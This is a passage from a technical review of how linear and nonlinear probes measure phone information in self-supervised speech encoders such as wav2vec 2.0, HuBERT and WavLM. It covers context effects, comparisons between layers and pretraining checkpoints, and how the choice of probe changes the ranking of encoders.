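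Features learned from unlabeled English can also transfer to other languages as well as features trained on English phone labels. Rivière and colleagues pretrained their modified CPC on 360 hours of unlabeled English and trained an English phone classifier on 100 hours of labeled English. They then trained linear layers on each model's features, using one hour of speech from each of ten other languages. The average phone error rate was 44.5% with both sets of features, compared with 87.6% for a whole network trained from scratch on the same data.

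Choi and colleagues' 2026 study of phonetic context used words from 95 languages that were absent from pretraining. Arithmetic on phone vectors, such as turning [p] into [b], also worked there with single frames. The broad organisation of phones therefore doesn't depend on pretraining the encoder on the language, even if doing so sharpens it.

### Traces of a forgotten language

Plantinga and colleagues used probes to test whether a network retains any information about a language it can no longer recognise. Research on international adoptees, who can lose all conscious knowledge of their birth language and still relearn its sounds faster than other people, inspired the study. The networks were speech recognisers trained on transcripts, so the results may not apply to self-supervised encoders.

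After a network trained briefly on German and then switched to French, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German transcript fell to 25.9% within 4,000 updates, about the same as when the researchers gave its decoder scrambled input (25.4%). Its final accuracy on French was 93.6%, nearly the same as the 93.7% of a network trained only on French.

Linear probes nevertheless found traces of German in this network. Their advantage over probes on the French-only network was clearest in layers 1 to 4, weaker in layers 5 to 8 and absent in layers 9 to 12.

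The control network, which had learned English before French, also had part of this advantage. To test whether early German in particular mattered, Plantinga and colleagues then trained the networks on German. The network with early German reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer updates than the French-only network and 12.8% fewer than the English-first network.

They then swapped layers between the networks trained on German and then French and those trained only on French. Swapping the earliest layers, where the probes had found the clearest trace of German, reduced the relearning advantage most. From recognition accuracy alone, they would have concluded that the networks had retained no German.

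## Whether the probe reads the current sound or its surroundings

High frame accuracy, even on new speakers and recordings, doesn't show which part of a recording the probe's predictions depend on. For the last consonant of "potato", the frame's vector may reflect the sound in that frame. It may also reflect the vowel before it, which helps identify the t because the tongue starts rising towards it while the speaker is still voicing the vowel, an overlap phoneticians call coarticulation. Or it may reflect the rest of the word, since no other English word fits "pota_o". A Transformer's attention layers allow all three to contribute to the vector at every frame.

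### How much of the recording a vector uses

Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, trained a linear phone probe on every layer of HuBERT, then gave the encoder only a window of audio around each frame and applied the same probes. Very short windows raised the probes' error a lot, but with a 2-second window they did about as well as with the full recording. HuBERT's vectors did not settle until the window reached 4 seconds, and Meng and colleagues conclude that the model uses about 2 seconds of audio on either side of a frame.

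Most of that range has little effect. A second test measured how strongly a tiny change at each input frame alters a given output vector. The input frame at the same position had by far the largest influence, and influence dropped steeply on both sides. The influence of other frames grew from layer 1 to layer 7 and then levelled off. In HuBERT's upper layers, the span of influential frames was about as wide as in a Transformer trained to classify phones and much narrower than in one trained to classify words. This makes it less likely that most phone labels come from information about whole words, but doesn't rule this out for sounds that are hard to hear.

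A longer context can also make phones harder to tell apart. Robertson and Dunbar (2023), in *Bigger is not Always Better*, modified CPC to control exactly how much audio it used. Phones were easiest to tell apart from its vectors with about 40 milliseconds of preceding context, and much harder beyond about 320 milliseconds.

### Labels from other moments

In *A predictive learning model can simulate temporal dynamics and context effects*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained 160 linear classifiers on vectors from a CPC encoder to identify the phone starting at a given onset. They trained one classifier for each 10-millisecond step from 800 milliseconds before the onset to 800 after. The classifiers did better than always guessing the most common phone for 540 milliseconds, starting 180 milliseconds before the onset. The average phone in these recordings lasts 84 milliseconds, so a single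 vector contains information about several phones.

Some of the information about a phone that lies outside its boundaries is in the sound itself. Classifiers on a log-mel spectrogram (the energies used to compute MFCCs) beat the baseline for 230 milliseconds, starting 110 milliseconds before the phone's onset. Liu and colleagues attribute this to coarticulation, to phones that last longer than average and possibly to alignment errors. With the CPC encoder, classifiers beat the baseline about 70 milliseconds earlier still, which is unsurprising because CPC learns by predicting the next 120 milliseconds.

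The vectors also kept successive phones separate. At an accuracy threshold of 40%, classifiers could identify a phone for more than 200 milliseconds, but no single classifier worked for more than 100 milliseconds. A classifier for the current phone therefore doesn't simply pick up the previous one.

### Three phones in one vector

Choi and colleagues (2026) studied how one vector can hold several phones without mixing them up. They used the Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, all pretrained on English, and two corpora with hand-marked phones, TIMIT and VoxAngeles. VoxAngeles has single words from 95 languages other than English.

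Their method relies on analogies between phones. Speakers close the lips for [b] and [p] and raise the tongue tip for [d] and [t]. The vocal folds vibrate for [b] and [d] but not for [p] and [t]. Suppose a vector had just three numbers, for voicing, lip closure and being a plosive:

- [b] = (1, 1, 1)
- [d] = (1, −1, 1)
- [t] = (−1, −1, 1)
- [p] = (−1, 1, 1)

Then [b] − [d] = (0, 2, 0), which changes only the place of articulation, from tongue tip to lips. Adding [t] gives (−1, 1, 1), which is [p].

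Vectors vary from one recording to the next, so the result is never exact. Choi and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between the result and [p] and compare it with two reference values. The upper value is the average similarity between two examples of [p] from different utterances, and the lower value is the average similarity between [p] and other phones. An analogy succeeds if its similarity falls between these values, and the success rate is the share of analogies that succeed. They use PanPhon, a database of phone features, to find 236 sets of four phones to test on TIMIT and 468 on VoxAngeles.

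Even a perfect analogy should fall below the upper value, because [b] − [d] + [t] combines the noise of three vectors. Suppose each vector is a fixed phone part of squared length 1 plus independent noise of squared length 0.5. Two examples of [p] then have a cosine of about 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67, while the cosine between [b] − [d] + [t] and [p] is only about 1 ÷ √(1.5 × 2.5) = 0.52.

The criterion is lenient at the lower end. The result doesn't need to be closer to [p] than to every other phone, and plain [t] would probably pass, because [t] and [p] have more in common than two random phones. An earlier paper by the same group, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, introduced the test and ran it on vectors averaged over each phone:

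| Features | Success on TIMIT (%) | Success on VoxAngeles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94 | 45 |
| WavLM | 92 | 93 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61 | 39 |
| MFCC | 19 | 19 |
| MFCC, computed on each phone's audio alone | 67 | 50 |

The last row, from the paper's appendix, weakens the case for learned structure in two of the encoders. MFCCs computed phone by phone beat wav2vec 2.0 on both corpora and HuBERT on VoxAngeles. WavLM clearly beats the MFCCs on both.

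In the later study, a single frame from the centre of the phone did as well as the average and often better. Choi and colleagues then applied the test to neighbouring phones. They grouped centre frames by the preceding phone. If the vector contains the previous phone's features, (frames after [b]) − (frames after [d]) + (frames after [t]) should resemble frames after [p]. The analogies held for the previous, current and next phone, mainly in later layers. In WavLM, they almost never held two phones away.

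They also computed a direction for each feature at each position. The direction for "the previous phone is voiced", for example, is the average of all centre frames that follow a voiced phone minus the average of those that follow an unvoiced one. In WavLM's last layer, the directions for different positions were nearly at right angles. That alone is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. The stronger evidence is that the same pattern recurred at every position, with the directions for "high" and "low" vowels pointing opposite ways and the direction for nasality close to that for voicing. There were also directions for phones two positions away, though they were shorter, so the vector contains more information about those phones than the near-zero success rate there suggests.

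If the directions for the current phone and its neighbours are at right angles, a linear probe can ignore the neighbours, just as it can ignore the speaker, by putting its weights along the current phone's directions. Choi and colleagues also found that evidence for "current phone" overtook evidence for "next phone" at TIMIT's hand-marked boundaries, so the vectors follow phone boundaries rather than a fixed stretch of time. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* uses this to find boundaries by predicting the previous phone's features from the current frame.

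Even if the probe reads the part of the vector that describes the current phone, the encoder may have filled in that part from the surrounding sound. When Choi and colleagues masked 10 frames (about 205 milliseconds), HuBERT's and WavLM's vectors for the masked frames grew more similar, layer by layer, to their vectors for the unmasked sound.

### Removing the sound

The direct test is to delete a sound and probe the frames where it was. Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2025), in *Under the Hood*, did this with 30 English words and 30 pseudowords (invented but pronounceable words), pairing "taxonomy" with "nastonomy", for example. One speaker recorded them all, and the deleted sound was always an m, n, r or l at the start of the last syllable.

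One study compared clean recordings with four altered versions: noise added to the sound, noise replacing it, a wide silent gap that also removed most traces of coarticulation next to it, and a narrow silent gap that kept those traces. Small neural networks trained on TIMIT classified the sound's place of articulation, manner of articulation and voicing from the average of its frames. The encoders were Whisper's and a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on transcripts, so the results may not carry over to purely self-supervised encoders.

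Accuracy was highest on clean audio, followed by audio with added noise, the narrow gap, the wide gap, and noise in place of the sound. The difference in accuracy between the narrow and wide gaps measures coarticulation. For place of articulation in wav2vec 2.0, the probe was at least as accurate with the narrow gap as with noise added to an intact sound, so it got much of its information from the edges of the neighbouring sounds.

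Listeners tend to hear a missing sound as present when noise covers the gap, but not when the gap is silent. The networks, by contrast, did worse with noise than with silence, and 74% of wav2vec 2.0's errors with noise were fricatives, the hissing class that includes s and f. The replacement is therefore never neutral, because the vector also represents the noise or silence that filled the gap.

For wav2vec 2.0, the odds of a correct place of articulation were 1.8 times as high in words as in pseudowords, and the odds of a correct manner were 2.5 times as high. Whisper showed no difference. This suggests that the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 uses some knowledge of words. But Gessinger and colleagues' statistical model estimates a single advantage for words across all five conditions, so it can't show whether words help more when the sound is missing, which is the relevant prediction here.

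Huo and Dunbar found further evidence that single frames contain word information. They predicted each HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 vector from its phoneme label and subtracted the prediction, which roughly removes each phoneme's average vector. They also did this for groups of three phonemes. In the best layers, a linear probe could still identify the word for most frames of longer words, scoring well above the 50.3% expected from guessing the most common word for each three-phoneme group. The subtraction did not remove all phoneme information, since a phoneme probe on the remainder still scored 26–29% in the middle layers, compared with 11.6% for always guessing the most common label.

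### The same sound in different contexts

Context can also change the vector of a sound that is present. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* created an 11-step series of sounds from l to r and put a t or an s before each one. English allows "tr" but not "tl" at the start of a word, and "sl" but hardly ever "sr", so listeners hear an ambiguous sound as r after t and as l after s. A wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on transcripts switched from l to r at step 4 after t and at step 6 after s.

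The purely self-supervised version had a similar but smaller bias, starting around layer 4 or 5. A network with random weights and one trained on non-speech sounds had none, so the bias comes from training on speech. The bias was usually largest for the most ambiguous sounds, which suggests that it affects probes more on mumbled or noisy speech than on clear audiobooks. All the stimuli came from two synthetic voices.

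Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026), in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, looked for a comparable effect with Mandarin tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words. A low tone starts higher after a tone that ends high, and listeners compensate for this. In a wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on 1,000 hours of Mandarin without transcripts, the similarity between vectors showed no such compensation at any layer, but linear probes on the same vectors showed some. Kirby and colleagues attribute this to the probes' training on tone labels. They take high probe accuracy as a sign that the tone categories are accessible in the vectors, not that the model encodes tonal context.

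### Tests for a phone probe

These experiments suggest five tests that need only a frozen encoder and some extra recordings.

| Test | If the score is high | If the score is low |
|---|---|---|
| Train the probe to name the phone one or two places earlier or later | The vector contains information about neighbours, so context may have helped with the current phone | A linear probe finds little about neighbours |
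| Cut the audio to a short window around the frame | The sound and its closest neighbours are enough | The label needed wider context, or the encoder copes badly with short clips |
| Replace the sound with silence or the encoder's mask placeholder | The surroundings are enough to recover the phone | The label came mostly from the sound itself |
| Repeat the replacement test in pseudowords | Coarticulation and common phone sequences are enough | If the score in real words is higher, word knowledge contributed |
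| Probe the convolutional layers | 25 milliseconds of audio are enough | Context helped, or the Transformer made the phones easier to separate |

The shifted-label test needs its own baseline, because knowing one phone helps predict its neighbours. In English, the sound before "ng", as in "sing", is nearly always a vowel. A researcher can build the baseline by counting which phone most often comes before each phone in the training data, then using that table to guess the previous phone from the true current label. If the table is right 15% of the time and the shifted probe 45%, the vector contributes at least 30 points of accuracy beyond what the table gets from the current label.

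A probe tested on cut audio should be retrained on cut audio. Otherwise, its results combine the effect of missing context with that of a shift in the encoder's vectors. Kirby and colleagues trained their tone probes on syllables from whole utterances. When they tested the probes on isolated syllables, the probes no longer switched cleanly from one tone to the other, and those on the fine-tuned model mostly predicted the same tone whatever the pitch. Comparing several window lengths is more informative than choosing one.

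The mask embedding has an advantage over noise and silence in the replacement test because wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were pretrained with it. Masking only the phone's frames leaves coarticulation in the neighbouring frames, and masking another 40 or 60 milliseconds on each side removes much of it. The probe's weights should stay fixed, because the test is whether the encoder restores the vector that the probe normally uses.

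The convolutional comparison is the easiest to run but the hardest to interpret. In Huo and Dunbar's results, the score rose from 46% on HuBERT's convolutional output to 70% after its first Transformer layer. A probe on several neighbouring convolutional vectors would show how much of that gap is due to nearby sound alone. Whether the convolutional score is low or high, coarticulation may still contribute to the Transformer score, because it also changes the sound within the 25 milliseconds that each convolutional vector covers.

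### Phones or phonemes

All these tests take the labels as given, which limits what a score can show about phonemes. The usual English labels give the p of "pin" and the p of "spin" the same label. Suppose the encoder puts the first at (2, 0), the second at (0, 2) and b at (0, 0). The two kinds of p are farther from each other (2.83) than either is from b (2), but a probe that answers "p" whenever the coordinates add up to more than 1 makes no errors. With finer labels, a probe could separate all three just as well, so neither score would show that the encoder has a category for /p/.

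Martin and colleagues ran their test on "peak", "speak" and "beak" with both phonemic and phonetic labels. The phonetic labels group the p of "speak" with the b of "beak", since neither has a puff of breath. Both sets of labels gave nearly perfect scores on HuBERT's full vectors. On the reduced vectors, phonemic labels scored higher than phonetic ones in the late convolutional and early Transformer layers, but the gap narrowed somewhat in later layers.

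Better results with the phonemic labels could have been evidence for phonemes, but the untrained network and the one trained on other sounds also did better with those labels. Martin and colleagues suspect that their single speaker pronounced these consonants unusually, and conclude that some confounds probably remain.

There is another confound that their extra class of sounds after s doesn't remove. It stops a probe from relying on the s alone, but a linear probe can combine the s with other features. Give each sound a 1 or 0 for *s* (an s comes before it), *a* (it is aspirated) and *c* (the lips close). Let the probe score /p/ as 2*s* + 2*a*, /b/ as 1, and the extra class as 2*s* + 2*a* + 1 − 2*c*:

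| Sound | *s* | *a* | *c* | Score for /p/ | Score for /b/ | Score for extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p in "peak" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| p in "speak" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b in "beak" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| l in "sleek" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The class with the highest score is correct every time, although none of the three features is a phoneme. Choi and colleagues found that features of the previous phone are linearly readable from the current frame, so a probe could realistically work this way.

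Another way to separate the two levels is to look at sounds that change to match a neighbour. English speakers often say "clean pan" as "cleam pan", because the lips are already closing for the p. Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, probed a wav2vec 2.0 speech recogniser on such phrases. In the final layers, its representation shifted from the m the speaker produced to the intended n. Accuracy against hand-made phonetic labels would fall at such frames as the network moved closer to the phoneme. The recogniser learned from transcripts, which spell the word with an n, so the result doesn't show that training on audio alone would produce the shift.

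A better test for phonemes is to train the probe on one variant and test it on another. For example, a researcher can train it to separate p from b only at the start of words, then test it on the p in "speak". The probe can't learn to use the s because no training example follows one. If it classifies the sound as p, the encoder places both kinds of p on the same side of the boundary. If it classifies the sound as b, the vectors reflect the sound rather than the phoneme.

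When a probe labels a sound "p", its result still needs to be compared with that of a probe on spectral features. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on vowels in one context, such as between two fricatives, and tested them in others. The classifiers transferred partly, but those using CPC features tended to transfer best where those using spectrograms did too. The correlation between the two was 0.60 across neighbouring sounds and 0.97 across positions in the word. Similar acoustics could explain most of that transfer, so only transfer well beyond the spectrogram's would be evidence that the encoder has learned a phoneme.

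## Comparing layers, training checkpoints and models

Researchers mostly use phone probes to choose which layer of an encoder to use, to find when phones become linearly decodable during pretraining, or to decide which of two encoders is better. Ranking candidates avoids some of the problems with single scores. For example, if alignment errors lower every candidate's accuracy by five points, their order doesn't change. But a difference between two scores is only informative if the candidates are otherwise similar, so comparisons between layers of one encoder are more informative than comparisons between encoders from different laboratories.

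### Layers

Layers are the easiest to compare fairly, because all Transformer layers of an encoder come from the same pretraining run and produce vectors of the same size at the same times. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* compares the layers of six encoders, using a linear probe on single frames and different speakers for training and testing. Accuracy was highest in the late middle layers for wav2vec 2.0 and for data2vec, which learns to predict the vectors that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from the unmasked recording. For HuBERT and two versions of WavLM, accuracy stayed high through the last layer.

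On TIMIT, Tanibata and colleagues found similar profiles. Probes on HuBERT had a macro-F1 of about 0.68 in layers 1 to 3, 0.75 in layers 7 to 10 and 0.72 in the last two, whereas the score for wav2vec 2.0 fell by 0.14 between layers 8 and 12. Comparing only the two models' last layers therefore puts wav2vec 2.0 at a disadvantage.

The drop probably comes from wav2vec 2.0's training task, whose targets are rounded versions of the convolutional vectors. In *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) found that similarity to those vectors falls in the middle layers and rises again in the upper ones. To measure phone information without training a classifier, they averaged the middle third of each phone's frames, grouped the averages into 500 clusters and computed the mutual information between cluster and phone label. This information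 peaked at layers 6 and 7 in the 12-layer Base model. A 24-layer model pretrained on 60,000 hours of audio had two equal peaks, at layer 11 and at layers 18 and 19. The layers between them had less phone information and the most information about whole words. A model of the same size pretrained on 960 hours had no such dip, so the amount of audio probably caused it. A rule such as "use the layer two thirds of the way up" can therefore fail even within one family of encoders.

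The profile across layers also depends on whether the input is masked. Wav2vec 2.0 is trained on partly masked recordings, but probes normally use unmasked ones. When Pasad and colleagues masked the input and looked only at the masked frames, they found more phone information in the last two layers than with unmasked input, and less in all the others.

A lower score in a higher layer doesn't necessarily mean that the encoder has lost phone information, because attention may have spread it over neighbouring frames. Researchers should report scores for every layer as well as identify the best one, since adjacent layers often differ by less than the error in their scores.

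### Canonical correlation analysis

Many layer comparisons use canonical correlation analysis (CCA) instead of a probe. For phones, each encoder vector *x* is paired with a label *y* made of 39 numbers, 1 for the correct phone and 0 for the rest. CCA finds weights *v* and *w* that maximize the correlation between *v*·*x* and *w*·*y*, then finds further pairs that do the same while keeping their outputs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is an average of these correlations and is at most 1. Pasad and colleagues use a version that counts a correlation more heavily when its direction accounts for more of the input.

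Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is closely related to linear probing because both use weighted sums of a vector's entries. When the phoneme labels are one-hot vectors, CCA finds the same directions as linear discriminant analysis, a classical linear classifier. Agreement between CCA and linear probes is therefore expected, and is weaker support than agreement between two unrelated methods would be.

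Correlation and probe accuracy can still rank representations differently. If two equally common phones are coded as +1 and −1, and their vectors lie around +1 and −1 on a line with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation between code and position is 1 ÷ √1.25 = 0.89, and a linear probe misclassifies 2.3% of the vectors. If the standard deviation is 1, the correlation is 0.71 and the error 15.9%. If instead one phone is always at −1 and the other is at 1 half the time and at 9 the other half, perhaps because it has two pronunciations, a linear probe makes no errors, but the correlation is 3 ÷ √17 = 0.73, about the same as in the case with 15.9% errors.

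In *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) computed CCA scores for every layer of eleven encoders, using about 7,000 phone examples at a time. The results match the probe profiles. In encoders that learn to recover their own convolutional vectors, such as wav2vec 2.0, the scores peaked in the middle layers and dropped at the top. In encoders that predict clusters taken from a Transformer layer, such as HuBERT and WavLM, phone information was concentrated in higher layers. An untrained network's vectors hardly changed from layer to layer, so the profiles come from training.

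### Probing through pretraining

Tanibata and colleagues tracked how these profiles developed during training. They saved checkpoints of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 at intervals from 100 updates onward and trained their TIMIT probes on every layer of each checkpoint. The macro-F1 of wav2vec 2.0's best layer rose from about 0.18 at 100 updates to 0.75 by 50,000 and 0.83 at the end. HuBERT's rose more slowly, reaching 0.48 at 5,000 updates, 0.60 at 50,000 and 0.76 at the end.

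The final gap doesn't show that wav2vec 2.0's method is better for phones, because wav2vec 2.0 had processed about six times as much audio as HuBERT by the end of training. Each update used 16.8 million audio samples for wav2vec 2.0 and 4.4 million for HuBERT. Wav2vec 2.0 trained for 650,000 updates and HuBERT's second stage for 400,000. Tanibata and colleagues say that absolute scores aren't comparable between the two models.

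Comparing HuBERT's two stages is fairer. In stage 1, the encoder trains for 250,000 updates to predict clusters of MFCC frames. Stage 2 starts from new random weights and trains for 400,000 updates to predict clusters of the vectors from stage 1's sixth layer. The study's plots count updates across both stages, so the point at 500,000 is an encoder 250,000 updates into stage 2. That encoder and the finished stage 1 encoder have the same architecture, loss, audio and number of updates, and differ only in their training targets.

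| Probe | Best layer, stage 1, 250,000 updates | Best layer, stage 2, 250,000 updates | Mean macro-F1 of layers 10–12, end of stage 1 | Mean macro-F1 of layers 10–12, end of stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 5 | 9 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Linear | 5 | 9 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The best layer moved from 5 to 9 with both probes, so the move doesn't depend on whether the probe has a hidden layer. The evidence for the move is still weak, because at the end of stage 1 the best layer's margin over the next best was under 0.002, and each encoder comes from a single run. The rise in layers 10 to 12 is much larger than that margin, but one encoder had 250,000 updates and the other had 400,000, so extra training may explain part of it.

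Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, had already run a fuller version of this test. They built a second HuBERT that used wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss, and trained both versions for two rounds of 250,000 updates each. They scored every layer with CCA. Above layer 9, the correlation with phone identity fell steeply in both first-round encoders but in neither second-round encoder. The choice of loss made no comparable difference.

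The second-round encoders depend on the training of the first, so total training time could have explained HuBERT's high scores in the last layers. To check, Huo and Dunbar trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for 500,000 updates, and its results across layers followed the pattern of a first-round encoder. HuBERT's high scores therefore come from its second set of targets, which are produced by a network that already represents phones. A third round brought no appreciable change for phones, although the correlation with word identity kept rising.

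Both studies trained one encoder per condition. de Heer Kloots and colleagues trained two encoders with different random seeds for wav2vec 2.0 and for each HuBERT stage, all on the same 831 hours of Dutch. Stage 2 HuBERT again kept its phone structure in the last layers. The layer profiles formed between 10,000 and 50,000 updates and didn't shift much afterwards, and different kinds of structure emerged in a similar order for both seeds. Tanibata and colleagues likewise found that wav2vec 2.0's best layer settled at 7 or 8 by about 20,000 updates.

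De Heer Kloots and colleagues measured clustering with the silhouette score instead of classification accuracy, which earlier work had found less sensitive to small differences between checkpoints. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and compares a vector's average distance to others of the same phone with its distance to the nearest other phone. Accuracy stops rising once every vector is on the right side of the boundary, but the silhouette score keeps rising as the groups tighten. All the test recordings came from one man, so the study can't show when the encoders learn to separate phones across voices.

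Probing each checkpoint requires labelled speech, and some researchers have looked for signals that don't require labels. One candidate is the pretraining loss, which Chung and colleagues found tracked phone error more closely for encoders that predict or reconstruct acoustic features, such as APC, than for contrastive ones such as CPC. *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) found that measures of how many directions the vectors use predicted word error rate better than the loss. On speech from another corpus, the best correlation was −0.885 after 50,000 updates. At 200,000 updates, the models' word error rates were within 2.8 points of each other, and these measures could no longer rank them well.

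### S-JEPA, HuBERT and WavLM

Comparing finished encoders is harder, and the result may depend on the probe. Like HuBERT, S-JEPA predicts clusters for masked speech, but its targets are probabilities over all the clusters rather than a single cluster. Ioannides and colleagues compared it with HuBERT Base and WavLM Base, using a linear probe and one with two hidden layers of 256 units. The table also gives LibriSpeech word error rates from the SUPERB benchmark, which trains a small speech recogniser on the frozen encoder. The pretraining hours for HuBERT and WavLM come from Pasad, Shi and Livescu.

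| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Pretraining hours | Linear probe (%) | Nonlinear probe (%) | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM Base | 94.7 | 960 | 86.1 | 87.5 | 6.21 |
| HuBERT Base | 94.7 | 960 | 84.8 | 86.5 | 6.42 |
| S-JEPA | 51.8 | about 83,000 | 82.8 | 88.0 | 12.10 |

S-JEPA ranks last with the linear probe and first with the nonlinear one. Ioannides and colleagues suggest that a nonlinear probe recovers more of the phone information in S-JEPA's vectors. This is plausible, since adding hidden layers to the probe raised S-JEPA's score by 5.2 points, compared with 1.4 for WavLM and 1.7 for HuBERT.

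The protocol in the paper's appendix allows other explanations of the results. The probes read only the last layer, so S-JEPA's linear score might be higher at another layer. The linear probe used the same penalty for all three encoders, which may have suited some better than others. The random split let the same speakers appear in both training and test data. The nonlinear probe has about 280,000 parameters, compared with the linear probe's 52,000, so it has more capacity to learn details of particular recordings. S-JEPA's vectors also contained the most information about which chapter a recording came from. Repeating the comparison with different speakers in the training and test data would show whether S-JEPA keeps its lead.

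The lead is only 0.5 points, and a new pretraining run could change it by more than that. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, measured this kind of variation by training small S-JEPA encoders in pairs. Both encoders in a pair had the same starting weights, data order and masks. One used the normal targets, and the other used targets that kept the most likely cluster's probability but reassigned the remaining probabilities to randomly chosen clusters. He and colleagues trained linear phone probes on LibriSpeech's clean development set and tested them on its 40 test speakers.

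The normal targets gave higher phone accuracy in all three pairs, by 1.55, 0.12 and 1.07 points, but a researcher who had trained only the second pair would have found almost no effect. Resampling test speakers doesn't measure this variation between pairs, because it keeps the trained encoders fixed. These encoders trained on 20 hours of speech for 10,000 updates, and full-size runs may vary less. But with one run per encoder, a gap of half a point, or even the 1.3 points between WavLM and HuBERT, isn't strong evidence that one training method is better. The gap can still help someone choose between these particular checkpoints.

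### How the probe changes a ranking

In *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023) tested how much the ranking of encoders depends on the probe. They evaluated nine frozen encoders on seven tasks, with two different probes for each task, and computed the rank correlation between the two sets of results. This correlation is 1 if both probes rank the encoders in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

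| Task | First probe | Second probe | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, LibriSpeech | Recurrent | Conformer (attention and convolution) | 0.97 |
| Speech recognition, Buckeye | Recurrent | Convolutional | 0.56 |
| Speech recognition, Welsh | Recurrent | Small feed-forward | 0.62 |
| Speech recognition, Basque | Recurrent | Small feed-forward | 0.15 |
| Speaker verification | X-vector network | ECAPA-TDNN, a newer speaker network | 0.75 |
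| Emotion recognition | Linear, on the average vector | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.34 |
| Intent classification | Linear, on the average vector | Recurrent | 0.66 |

On Buckeye, WavLM Large ranked fourth with the recurrent probe and first with the convolutional one. Large encoders also had a bigger advantage with simple probes. In emotion recognition, the Large version of all four encoder families beat the Base version with a linear probe, but only WavLM's did with the stronger probe. For intent classification, the stronger probe reduced the average gap between Large and Base versions from 14.2 points to 3.3.

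The encoders' order was stable only for LibriSpeech recognition, where a third probe confirmed it. Zaiem and colleagues suspect that the order held there because the encoders' pretraining data includes LibriSpeech. They didn't test frame-level phone classification, so their figures can't be applied directly to phone probes. But the S-JEPA reversal is an example of the same problem, as is the change in order between TERA and APC when the probe got eight frames instead of one.

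A ranking should come with results from at least a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer. If both give the same order, the ranking is more trustworthy. If they disagree, the linear result is still the right one to use for claims about how easily a linear classifier can identify phones.

### Vector size, frame rate and pretraining audio

The encoders compared in *Orthogonality and isotropy* differ in more than their training method. The CPC model produces a 512-dimensional vector every 10 milliseconds and was pretrained on 6,000 hours of speech. The Transformer encoders produce a 768-dimensional vector every 20 milliseconds, and all but one were pretrained on 960 hours.

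Larger vectors give a linear probe more parameters and more directions for separating the classes. With 39 phones, the probe has 20,007 parameters on 512 dimensions, 29,991 on 768 and 39,975 on the 1,024 dimensions of most Large models. Principal component analysis can reduce all vectors to the same size, but it keeps the directions with the most variance, which may not be those that separate phones. Researchers should report scores for both the full and the reduced vectors. If the models rank in the same order on both, vector size probably didn't determine the ranking.

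An encoder with a 10-millisecond hop gives the probe twice as many training frames from the same recording as one with a 20-millisecond hop, and the share of frames that contain a phone boundary is about half as large. A fair test trains and scores every probe at the same moments, for example one every 20 milliseconds, using the vector from each encoder whose frame centre is closest. Longer hops still blur short phones, but that difference comes from the encoders themselves.

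Differences in pretraining audio matter most when explaining why one encoder outscores another. S-JEPA had over 80 times as much audio as WavLM Base and about half the parameters, so comparing their scores can't show whether soft targets work better than single cluster numbers. Huo and Dunbar, He and colleagues, and de Heer Kloots and colleagues could draw conclusions about training methods because they trained all the encoders in each comparison on the same audio.

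### Do better probe scores mean better speech recognition?

Within one encoder, phone scores are a good guide to which layers will work best for recognition. Pasad, Shi and Livescu trained recognisers on single frozen layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Across layers, phone CCA scores correlated well with both phone and word recognition results, and the best layer was always among the six with the highest phone scores. For three of the encoders, the best single layer made 4% to 9% fewer word errors than a learned mixture of all layers.

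Across ten combinations of encoder and task, the weights learned for a mixture of layers had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with each layer's performance, compared with 0.90 for a CCA score based on word labels. This weakens Liu, Li and Lee's argument for using the last layer, because it relied on learned weights.

Pasad, Chou and Livescu used the layer profile to improve a recogniser. The top layers of wav2vec 2.0 had less phone and word information, so they reset up to three of them to random weights before fine-tuning. With ten minutes of transcribed speech, the word error rate fell from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours, it fell only from 11.3% to 10.9%.

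Even within one encoder, a layer's phone CCA score does not always predict how well a recogniser trained on that layer will work. Layers 22 and 24 of wav2vec 2.0 Large had a respectable score of 0.6, but the recognisers trained on them failed to converge.

The evidence across encoders is more limited. Ji and colleagues compared linear probes for articulatory features with phone recognition on TIMIT, and report a correlation of 0.949 between the average F1 score and the phone error rate. The sign should be negative, since better probes went with fewer errors. The correlation comes from only four sets of features, one of which was MFCCs, so its 95% confidence interval extends from almost −1 to slightly above zero. Liu, Yeh and Glass's information estimates also tracked SUPERB's phone error rates among encoders of the same size.

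Higher phone accuracy on a nonlinear probe doesn't always mean better word recognition. S-JEPA had the highest nonlinear phone accuracy of the three encoders, but about twice the word error rate of the other two. The linear probe ranked all three in the same order as word recognition did, though this would happen by chance one time in six. The recogniser in SUPERB is nonlinear, with about 40 million parameters, so the form of S-JEPA's phone information can't fully explain its weak recognition. In the 2017 work on DeepSpeech2, the lighter network had higher phone accuracy at its best layer but made more word errors.

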